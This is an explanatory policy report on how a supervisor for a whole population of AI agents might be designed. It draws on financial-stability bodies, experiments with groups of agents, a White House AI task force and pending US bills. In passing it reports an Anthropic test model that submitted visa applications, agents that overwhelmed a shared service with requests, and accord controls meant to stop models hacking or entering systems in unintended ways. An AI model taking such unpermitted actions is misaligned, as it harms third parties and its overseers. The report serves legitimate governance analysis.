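# Institutional design of an ecosystem-level supervisor for AI agents

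## What a supervisor for a whole population of AI agents would do

An ecosystem-level supervisor for AI agents would be responsible for the stability of all the agents in use and the systems they share, rather than the safety of one product or firm. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The user sets the goal but the agent chooses how to reach it, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls "solution autonomy". An agent's actions can therefore surprise the firm that uses it.

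The agent ecosystem is all deployed agents and the models, platforms and services they share. An agent platform is a company or service that runs, hosts or connects agents for many users. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a system and disrupts functions many people depend on, such as payments or hospital supplies, though statutory definitions vary.

Nobody currently has a view of the whole ecosystem. Reed and colleagues point out that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not its eventual uses, while the firm that uses it knows the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. A firm can also watch its own agents closely and still miss a pattern across many firms in which those agents take part, which Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. Reid and colleagues also give a reason for patience. In mid-2026, they interviewed marketplaces, insurers,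 financial firms and startups and found few systems of deliberately connected agents. Agents from different owners mostly met by accident, in shared documents, calendars and code. Much of the case for a supervisor therefore concerns a population of agents that is still forming.

### Three routes to a joint failure

Many companies build their agents on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models, or a bad update to it, reaches all of these agents at about the same time, and adding more agents of the same make gives no protection. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put the point into mathematics. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own name.) They split each agent's loss into a private error, independent of the other agents' errors and with average μ, and a common shock of size M that hits every agent with probability p.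 In a large population the private errors average out. The common shock does not. Their yardstick is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. If s is the share of cases that counts as worst, and p is no larger than s, the loss per agent in those cases tends towards

M × p / s + μ,

while the ordinary expected loss is only M × p + μ. Suppose the shock costs 100 per agent and strikes in one period out of a hundred. It then adds 1 to the expected loss but 20 to the loss in the worst 5 percent of periods, however large the population grows.

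Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggest that agents built on one model are very alike: of 30 agents that started a programming project at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where contexts and models differ. A small experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why variety matters. Each of nine agents in a group could send a request to A, send it to B, or wait, and the group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one condition, all nine agents saw the same random number in their instructions. In the other, the researchers distributted the same set of numbers so that every agent in a group saw a different one. For one model, the total number of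 requests to A hardly changed (158 against 160 of 216), but the mix of requests within groups changed enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job. An inspector who examined those agents one at a time would have found almost no difference between the two conditions.

Agents can also fail together because they react to one another. Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which many shopping agents watch a few sellers. One seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all switch to it, the surge makes it raise the price, and they all leave for the next seller, where the cycle repeats, even though every agent has done what its user wanted. The nearest real precedent is the Flash Crash of 2010, when about $1 trillion of US share value briefly vanished. Algorithmic trading was one contributor, though those programs were far simpler than today's agents.

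Nagaraj and Lee add two results on this route. If each agent copies a fraction λ of its peers' average behaviour, the average loss grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is one half. If copying increases under stress, agents move together even when each runs on a different model, so a variety of models would not fully solve the problem. The second result rests on a conjecture, since no experiment has yet tested whether agents copy more under stress. Some evidence from ordinary conditions is reassuring. In a herding experiment they cite, language models followed their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human finance professionals.

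Faults can also spread from agent to agent. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and credentials, and persuades another 0.4 with messages that look legitimate. An outbreak through either channel alone would die out, because each figure is below one. Together they add up to 1.2, and by Nagaraj and Lee's formula an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31 percent of the population. An auditor who checked only the technical links would miss this risk and approve the system.

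The remaining route is a service that all the agents depend on, such as a payment link, a tool server or a queue for computing jobs. The agents don't need to share a model or have any contact with each other. A bad change to a popular tool server reaches every agent that connects to it, and the operator may not know which agents those are. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. Agents can also overwhelm the service themselves. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth, they began to poll it 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

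### What experiments with groups of agents have found

Two studies from 2026 test directly whether good behaviour in one agent carries over to a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both requirements on the data provided, so the experiment measured which one the single agent and the team each gave up.

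With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the last two. On a second job, recommending news while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a single agent's test results did not predict how the team would perform, and the team's results on one job did not predict its results on the other.

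In the sepsis runs, the main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, tested the assembled program less often, and were less likely to repair a harm they had noticed. Controlling for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across all models from 24 points to 4. This explanation fits the recommender less well. Peer review and group chat did not reliably help on either job. A safety lead with authority to change any file, combined with a written safety specification for the whole system, worked best.

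A firm can appoint such a lead over its own nine agents, but nobody can do so when the agents belong to different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this second case. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having one coordinating agent serve everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models from three developers. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30 percent of the best achievable value, while the coordinator reached 64 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four members to sixteen.

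The gap varied, however. In a simulated clinic, 17 to 52 agents each tried to get an urgent patient seen. When each patient's facts arrived in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 92.8 percent of the time in teams and 96.8 percent with a coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, the rates were 56.9 and 92.6 percent. Better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the rate with a coordinator. In shared food orders and bookings, a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of failed Opus 5 runs, while rerunning them without the rule fixed 46 percent. Whoever controls the shared service can evidently prevent some of these failures. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that workspaces that arise on their own may have no team lead or added guidance. A public body has its best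 claim to a role in those workspaces.

The two studies don't show how often joint failures would occur among real companies' agents, how far they would spread or how much they would cost. The researchers deliberately built scarcity or conflict into the tasks. The groups were small, and the first study used only Claude models. The single coordinator is a useful comparison in a laboratory, but rival banks or shops are unlikely to hand their business to one shared agent. Real markets also have contracts, staff who notice odd invoices, and firms that learn from their mistakes. Neither study included anything like a public supervisor, so the results don't show whether one would help.

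### One firm or the whole system

Financial supervisors met the same problem in 2008. Until then, their work had been mostly microprudential, aimed at the soundness of each firm. Many banks held securities backed by American mortgages and paid for them with short-term loans. When house prices fell and lenders pulled back, a bank could protect itself by selling, but its sales lowered the value of what other banks held and pushed them to sell too. On 15 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold many large banks protection against losses on such securities. All three routes were present: the same exposure in many firms, firms that reacted to one another, and dependence on a single provider. After the crisis, governments set up bodies for macroprudential supervision,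 which aims at the stability of the whole system. These included the US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB).

The distinction carries over to AI agents better than the tools do. A bank's capital can absorb losses because both are money, and later income can make up for a loss. Nagaraj and Lee find no equivalent for an agent that takes an irreversible action. They conclude that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove this part of the risk. Only prevention can, either by putting the dangerous action out of the agents' reach or by limiting shared dependence on one model. This conclusion assumes that no review can stop the action in time. Where review sometimes can, it can partly replace prevention. All their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet fitted their model to real deployments. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial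 Markets*, makes a related conceptual argument that systemic effects depend less on how intelligent the models are than on how agents are distributed, coupled and governed. If that is right, even good tests of individual models leave out much of what a macroprudential supervisor would need to know.

### Five functions and one scenario

The work of such a supervisor divides into five functions, and one body need not hold them all.

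- Observe: collect data on incidents and on which agents depend on which models, platforms and services, and look for patterns that no single firm can see.
- Warn: alert firms, regulators or the public, perhaps with a duty on the recipient to act or explain, that is, to follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so.
- Designate: bring a named company or service under stricter supervision by a formal decision, ideally before it fails.
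- Intervene: order a company to change, pause or withdraw something, or keep its essential services running if it cannot.
- Coordinate abroad: share information and agree on measures with the authorities of other countries where the same platform operates.

In this invented scenario, a US company runs an agent platform that hospitals, banks and shops in North America and Europe use for purchasing. One morning it installs an update that changes how its agents read suppliers' order confirmations. Some agents no longer recognise a confirmation and place the same order again every few minutes. Others classify the duplicates as fraud and stop ordering. By noon, one hospital has nine deliveries of gloves on the way and no insulin on order, several banks have stopped booking cash deliveries for their ATMs, and shops have too much of some goods and are running out of others. The suppliers' selling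 agents, most of them on other platforms, treat the repeat orders as a surge in demand and raise prices or ration stock.

Every purchasing agent passed its customer's tests before the update. Each customer sees only its own orders, and the company at first sees heavy traffic and no obvious fault. Switching the platform off would end the duplicate orders but also stop hospital orders that still go through correctly. Someone has to notice that the trouble in hospitals, banks and shops is one problem, tell the others, and decide whether to have the update withdrawn. The European customers' authorities also need an answer from a company outside their territory.

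There are five proposals for who should be the supervisor. A council of existing regulators would bring together authorities that already hold powers and data in the sectors where agents work. A dedicated agency would have its own staff and legal powers, with the stability of the agent ecosystem as its main duty rather than an additional one. An industry-funded standards body would write and enforce rules under a government regulator, using engineers with inside knowledge of the platforms. An AI institute or office, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office, would gain or extend supervisory powers and build on its technical knowledge of advanced models. Sectoral regulators, each responsible for one industry or subject, would keep supervising their own areas and cooperate, because the harm occurs in places they already know, such as hospitals, banks and shops.

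## A council of existing regulators

A council would leave every regulator in place and bring their heads together, with a small staff, to look for risks that no member covers alone. The first argument for it is that a single failure can harm several sectors. When the purchasing platform in the scenario fails, hospitals, banks and shops are in trouble by noon, and no sectoral regulator is responsible for all three. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the ESRB's scientific advisers, describes a similar chain that ends in finance. If an AI system that governs an energy grid or a telecoms network fails, digital payments and trading platforms can stop, and the technical fault can soon become a financial crisis. A supervisor that looked only at banks might see no sign of it beforehand.

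The members also have legal powers already. A US bank supervisor can send examiners into a bank and ask which agents it uses and for what. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can sue companies in most industries for unfair or deceptive practices. A council can use its members' powers and expertise, while a new agency would have to obtain such powers from the legislature and then hire people who know, for example, how a hospital buys insulin.

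A council can also start sooner than a new agency. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created both FSOC and a new regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FSOC first met that October. The bureau, which had to hire staff and take over responsibilities from other agencies, opened in July 2011.

### How the US council works

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), some observers thought that gaps and silos among federal regulators had kept them from responding to the threats that built up before 2008. FSOC was created in response, to make the regulators work together.

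The Treasury secretary chairs the council. The other nine voting members are the heads of the Federal Reserve and seven other federal agencies, covering banks, credit unions, securities, derivatives, housing finance and consumer finance, and an independent insurance expert. The five nonvoting members are the director of the Office of Financial Research (OFR), which supplies data and analysis; the director of the Federal Insurance Office; and three state officials, for insurance, banking and securities. The Regulatory Review's *A Perilous Path to Financial Stability* (2014) describes the council as a hub-and-spoke forum for coordinating these 15 members.

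A typical meeting covers routine business. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) gives the Treasury's account of the closed session on 29 September 2026. Treasury staff presented their quarterly monitor of markets, banks and households, a working group reported on household finances and fraud, and three bank regulators described their new rules. The members then approved a budget and the minutes of the July meeting. President Trump signed a safety accord with six AI companies the same day, but the Treasury's account doesn't mention AI. A council monitors the areas its members regulate, and those areas didn't include AI developers.

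Most of FSOC's advice appears in its annual report, and no agency has a legal duty to answer it. The Dodd-Frank Act also lets the council recommend stricter standards for a risky activity, whichever firms engage in it. The agency in charge must then impose those standards or similar ones, or explain to the council within 90 days why it will not. FSOC reports to Congress on what the agency did. If no agency regulates the companies concerned, the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, provides only for a report to Congress recommending legislation. Members in a dispute over jurisdiction can ask the council for a recommendation, but the recommendation is not binding, according to the official text on govinfo.

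### How the European board works

The EU set up the ESRB at the end of 2010. The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs its General Board, and the governors of the 27 national central banks hold most of the votes. The other voting members are the ECB's vice-president, a member of the European Commission, the chairs of the EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, and the leaders of the board's two advisory committees. National supervisors attend without a vote. Central bankers therefore dominate the ESRB, whereas a member of the US president's cabinet leads FSOC.

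The ESRB can issue a warning, which identifies a risk, or a recommendation, which also asks named authorities or governments to address the risk by a certain date. Only a recommendation obliges its recipients to act or explain why they haven't. If the board finds an explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. It cannot fine anyone, overrule an authority or address a recommendation to a company. Adopting a recommendation or publishing a warning requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

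| Function | FSOC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Pools information from its members and the OFR; quarterly monitor and annual report | Pools information from EU and national authorities; regular risk indicators and a scientific committee |
| Warn | Annual report, with no duty to reply; recommendations on an activity, with a reply due within 90 days | Public or confidential warnings; recommendations under act or explain |
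| Designate | Can bring individual financial firms under stricter supervision | No power |
| Intervene | Can't give orders alone; a two-thirds vote must approve certain Federal Reserve restrictions on a firm that gravely threatens stability | No power; can send a confidential warning to the Council of the EU, which may declare an emergency |
| Coordinate abroad | Mostly through its members' own contacts and seats in international bodies | Covers all EU countries, with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein taking part; no authority over others |

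Both bodies are fairly well equipped for the first two functions. They depend on their members for the rest, apart from FSOC's power to designate.

### What followed from their warnings

FSOC gives advice every year but has hardly used its stronger power, which is to recommend stricter standards for an activity. *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, counts one use of this power, in 2012. In that case, a council member resisted and then partly gave way.

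It concerned money market funds, which hold short-term debt. Investors treat them much like bank accounts because a share is normally worth exactly one dollar. In September 2008, a large fund that held Lehman Brothers' debt could no longer pay a full dollar a share. Investors withdrew hundreds of billions of dollars from similar funds until the Treasury offered a guarantee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, tightened its rules in 2010. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted to go further, but she gave up in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners would not support her. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, asked FSOC to step in. That November, the council published several options for comment, including letting share prices rise and fall with the value of the debt.

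The SEC proposed its own rules in June 2013 and adopted them a year later. Certain funds for large investors had to let their share price float, and funds could charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. FSOC never issued a final recommendation, so the 90 days never began. The prospect of one seems to have helped persuade the SEC to act, but the SEC's staff had also finished a study that the reluctant commissioners had asked for, and the commission had a new chair. Despite the new rules, investors ran from some of these funds again in March 2020. The option to suspend withdrawals may have encouraged them to leave early, and the SEC abolished it in 2023.

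The ESRB has spoken out more often. It published its first eight warnings in November 2016, five more in 2019 and another five in early 2022, all on housing markets. Its first warning about the EU's financial system as a whole came in September 2022. Austria received one of the first eight warnings. It initially relied on non-binding lending guidance, and in early 2022 the ESRB published a recommendation that it adopt binding limits. From August 2022, Austrian banks could generally lend no more than 90 percent of a home's value, with repayments of no more than 40 percent of the borrower's income. The warning had led to a national rule, but this took almost six years, and Austria let the limits lapse in 2025.

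Some recipients took longer still. In December 2011, the ESRB recommended that every member state name an authority for macroprudential policy by law. Italy, whose central bank governor had a vote on the board throughout, did not create its committee until December 2023. The ESRB does check what recipients do and grades each of them from fully compliant to non-compliant, with separate grades for well-explained and poorly explained inaction. But staff from member institutions help with the grading, so members are partly grading one another.

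GAO, the American federal auditor, has repeatedly found shortcomings in FSOC. In 2012 it made nine recommendations, including that the council systematically collect and share indicators of risk and keep detailed records of its closed sessions. Two years later, GAO (2014) found that the council had taken some steps but still had work to do. A 2016 audit, quoted in Federal Times' *GAO says financial regulatory structure needs untangling*, noted that the council's recommendations "do not guarantee regulatory response". FSOC's staff believe that recommendations in the annual report could deal with most risks, but GAO still held in 2023 that the council's authority does not match its mission, partly because its recommendations are not binding.

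Research across countries is more favorable to councils. The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang studied which countries use the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during a lending boom and can draw on afterwards. Countries with a financial stability council were more likely to use it, and more likely still if the council had stronger powers and fewer member agencies. This correlation may not be causal, because governments that care about stability may both set up councils and use buffers.

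All of this evidence concerns risks that grow over years and regulators that already have a suitable tool. Dependence on one model or one popular tool server could grow in much the same way, and a council could monitor it and ask members to limit it. The comparison fails for a faulty update, which can do its damage in a morning. It also fails on legal authority, because the SEC already had full authority over money market funds when FSOC pressed it to act, while a council for AI agents might find that no member has authority over the company at fault.

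### An improvised council in the White House

The United States acquired something like a council for AI in October 2026. It began with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI), which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

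Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal effort. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and the investor David Sacks as members.

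The group adopted its charter on 15 October, 11 days after the announcement, and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees. Michael heads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael is to develop a channel for AI companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. The president's science advisers will write a risk report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

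Like any council, the task force depends on existing bodies for enforcement. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's leaders did warn companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

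On 3 December, task force members and the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The task force's 120-day term ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the second deadline, so unless Trump extends the term, the task force may not exist when the first audits are ready.

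The task force is strong evidence that a council can act quickly. It brought senior officials together within days and had dates from the largest developers within ten weeks of the accord. FSOC, which has statutory authority, took more than two years to publish its one proposal on money market funds. But the accord is microprudential, because all four of its layers operate within a single company. The closest it comes to addressing the ecosystem is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Of the task force's four leaders, only Ferguson heads a regulator, and none is responsible for hospitals, power or communications.

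### Which agencies would need a seat

A council for AI agents would have to cover the places where agents act and the services they share. In the United States, that suggests:

- the FTC, for consumers, competition and most companies without a regulator of their own;
- the Treasury secretary, who could speak for all of FSOC so that its members don't need ten seats;
- the health department, which includes the Food and Drug Administration;
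- the federal regulators of energy and of communications;
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of critical infrastructure to defend their systems;
- the government's AI institute, as the member that can test a model or reproduce a fault.

Some of these agencies already work together on AI. In June, CGTN (2026) described an executive order directing the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities. A council could build on this clearinghouse, but it would also have to cover faults that involve no vulnerability or attacker, such as agents misreading an order confirmation.

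The technical seat is the hardest to fill well. The US institute, which this year became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Other members would have less reason to act on test results if they suspected that the results had gone through the president's staff first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, offers a partial remedy. He wants the task force to use a national laboratory or federally funded research centre that has tested frontier AI, such as Sandia, to help decide what to measure. He also wants civil society groups to nominate an organisation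 to speak for the public, and allies such as the UK's AI Security Institute to have a forum. His proposals concern an industry-led standards body, but non-voting seats on a council would serve the same purpose.

Edge and Liang's result is a reason to keep the voting group small. The list above already has about seven votes, not counting the states, the Justice Department, or the data protection authorities that a European version would need. A workable compromise is to keep the voting group at this size and have a wider, non-voting group supply data and receive warnings.

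Even a council of every existing regulator would lack a member that supervises agent platforms. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that the main developers of AI are beyond the reach of financial supervisors. They are also beyond the reach of most other sectoral regulators, because an agent platform is not a bank, hospital or power company. The FTC comes closest, but its powers concern unfair, deceptive and anticompetitive conduct, and a company can cause a systemic failure without any of these. Under a statute like FSOC's, the council could only ask Congress for a law. Doing so before anything goes wrong would be one of its more useful tasks in its first year.

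### Slow, and protective of territory

Critics object that councils act slowly because each member protects its own jurisdiction, and the record largely supports them. The SEC commissioners who blocked Schapiro's plan had their own views on money market funds and no duty to prefer the council's. Austria and Italy took years. The head of an agency answers to the legislature for that agency's mission and gets little credit for preventing a disaster in another agency's sector.

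Defenders can reply that the delay would have been longer without a council. The SEC had dropped further reform of money market funds, and FSOC gave the Treasury secretary a lawful way to reopen the question. Regulators would also defend their territory against a new agency, perhaps more fiercely, since it would take powers from them. Part of the slowness also comes from the ninety-day period that Congress chose for changes in financial standards. A law for AI agents could keep that period for structural questions, such as how many hospitals may depend on one platform, and require an answer within hours during an incident. It could also let the chair issue an urgent warning without a vote, and make every refusal public so that members could not protect their territory in secret.

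These changes would help with the first two functions, observation and warning. But deadlines cannot give a member legal authority it doesn't have, and a public refusal embarrasses an agency only if people are paying attention. The objection is therefore much weaker for risks that build up over months, but it still mostly holds for emergencies.

### The scenario under a council

Suppose such a council exists when the purchasing platform installs its faulty update. At first, hospitals tell the health department that deliveries are wrong, and banks separately tell their supervisors that cash isn't reaching the ATMs. Shops have no specific regulator to tell. If each member waits until it understands the problem in its own sector, the council adds nothing that morning.

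If the law requires members to pass on reports of serious incidents in a common format that names the agent platform, a duty officer could see the same name in the health and banking reports by late morning. This is a realistic gain, since no customer or single regulator has both reports. The council calls the platform company, the AI institute tries to reproduce the fault, and the members warn their sectors. Hospitals go back to ordering insulin by telephone. Bank supervisors tell banks to book cash deliveries by hand. The FTC tells retailers, and the suppliers whose selling agents have raised prices, that the surge in demand isn't real.

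Someone still has to get the update withdrawn. The company will probably do it once it understands the problem, because its customers are leaving. If it disputes the diagnosis, or fears that a sudden reversal would cancel the good orders along with the bad, the council cannot compel it to act. The bank supervisors can press the banks, and the health department can press the hospitals, to disconnect from the platform, but they would lose their good orders too. The FTC could go to court, but it would have to show that a bad update is an unfair practice. In Europe, a board like the ESRB could warn national authorities within the day, but it could not address the American company.

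The Super Intelligence Force would do less well. Its planned reporting channel is for AI developers, but the purchasing company may only rent its model from one. The developer might not know anything is wrong, since the model works as before and the fault lies in the platform's update.

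## A dedicated agency with its own powers

A council of existing regulators would have no member that supervises agent platforms. A dedicated agency could fill that gap, because its main duty would be the stability of the agent ecosystem. It would also make responsibility clear. If an update at one platform disrupted hospitals and banks, the legislature would know which agency head to summon, and that person could not blame another regulator. Congress reasoned similarly about consumer finance in 2010. Seven federal agencies had shared the job of protecting borrowers, and for most of them it came second to keeping banks sound. The Dodd-Frank Act moved most of their consumer protection powers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had no other duty.

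An agency could also hire people solely for this work. A bank examiner may look at an agent platform once a year, while the agency's engineers would deal with platforms every day. How many engineers it has matters a good deal. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a proposed requirement to assess advanced models, which relies on the Commerce Department's AI institute, will carry real force only if the Commerce institute has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

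An agency with direct powers can act quickly. On the morning of 11 September 2001, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 did, and the airspace was clear by 12:15 p.m. The managers could act without convening other agencies because the FAA already had the radar picture, the controllers and the authority. An agency for AI agents would start with less, because private companies run the platforms, whereas the FAA runs air traffic control itself. Shutting down agents could also endanger people, for example by stopping a hospital's orders, whereas aircraft are safe once they have landed.

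### The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

The nearest financial equivalent is the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which has had statutory powers since April 2013. It is a committee of the Bank of England, not a separate agency. Six of its 13 members are Bank officials and five are outside experts. The others are the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets and how firms treat customers, and a non-voting Treasury official.

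The FPC can issue directions and recommendations. A direction is an order to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The regulator must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. Parliament approves in advance the tools that a direction may use, such as extra capital for lending to one sector or limits on large mortgages. The FPC can order a result but not the method or the date. A direction must apply to a class of firms rather than a named firm.

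A recommendation can address a wider range of issues and go to almost anyone, including the Treasury. The committee can require the FCA and PRA to act on a recommendation or explain why they won't, but other regulators and private bodies have no such obligation.

In June 2014, the committee recommended that lenders should make no more than 15 percent of their new mortgages at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. The limit took effect that October, whereas Austria's took years to do so. In 2015, the committee used a direction to tell the PRA to set a minimum ratio of capital to total lending and other exposures for the largest banks. The mortgage limit, its fastest well-known success, needed only a recommendation. It probably helped that the heads of both regulators sat on the committee, and this sort of overlap may matter more than binding powers.

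The committee did worse with a risk outside the two regulators' reach. British pension schemes had borrowed, often through specialised funds, to increase their exposure to government bonds. The committee had examined the danger in 2018, but it had no power to direct the Pensions Regulator, which oversaw the schemes. In September 2022, bond prices fell sharply, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, and their sales pushed prices down further. The committee recommended action on 28 September, and the Bank began buying bonds the same day. It had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October.

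Agent platforms are in a similar position to those pension schemes. They have no regulator for an ecosystem-level authority to direct, so the authority would need its own powers over them. It would also need to be able to give orders to a single company, since one company's update can start a wider problem. It would have no equivalent of a capital requirement, because nobody has yet agreed on a number that an agency could raise or lower to make a population of agents safer.

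### The proposals in Washington

Three serious bills in Congress would set up a federal regulator for frontier AI (the most capable models), but none has become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet put his name to the revision. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act a day later. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

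According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each of the three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether developers need permission before releasing them.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Whom it covers | What it requires |
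|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department; private verification organisations do the testing | Developers of frontier models | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The Commerce Department and its AI institute; government evaluators work inside the companies | Developers of frontier models | Tests before internal or external use, government-set safety standards, incident reports |
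| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department; private verification organisations do the testing | Developers of advanced models | Approval before a model's release |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, with which independent evaluators register | Developers of frontier models | Testing, published findings, independent evaluation, a security programme |

The July version of FRONTIER would have applied to frontier developers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as entities that have trained a frontier model or begun to. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. These developers would have had to maintain a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and report incidents. The private verifiers would have monitored them continuously and reported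 to the AI institute at least twice a year. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends private verifiers on the ground that the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology sees a case for government testing instead, which could be faster and more independent with only about five frontier developers.

SAFE takes that second course and goes further than the others. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the draft would impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The AI institute could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require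 meaningful human oversight of their development. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

MONITOR's licences would depart less from current practice than they seem to. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later steps amount to licensing.

Anthropic's draft is the narrowest. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), described the duties listed in the table. Developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than FRONTIER.

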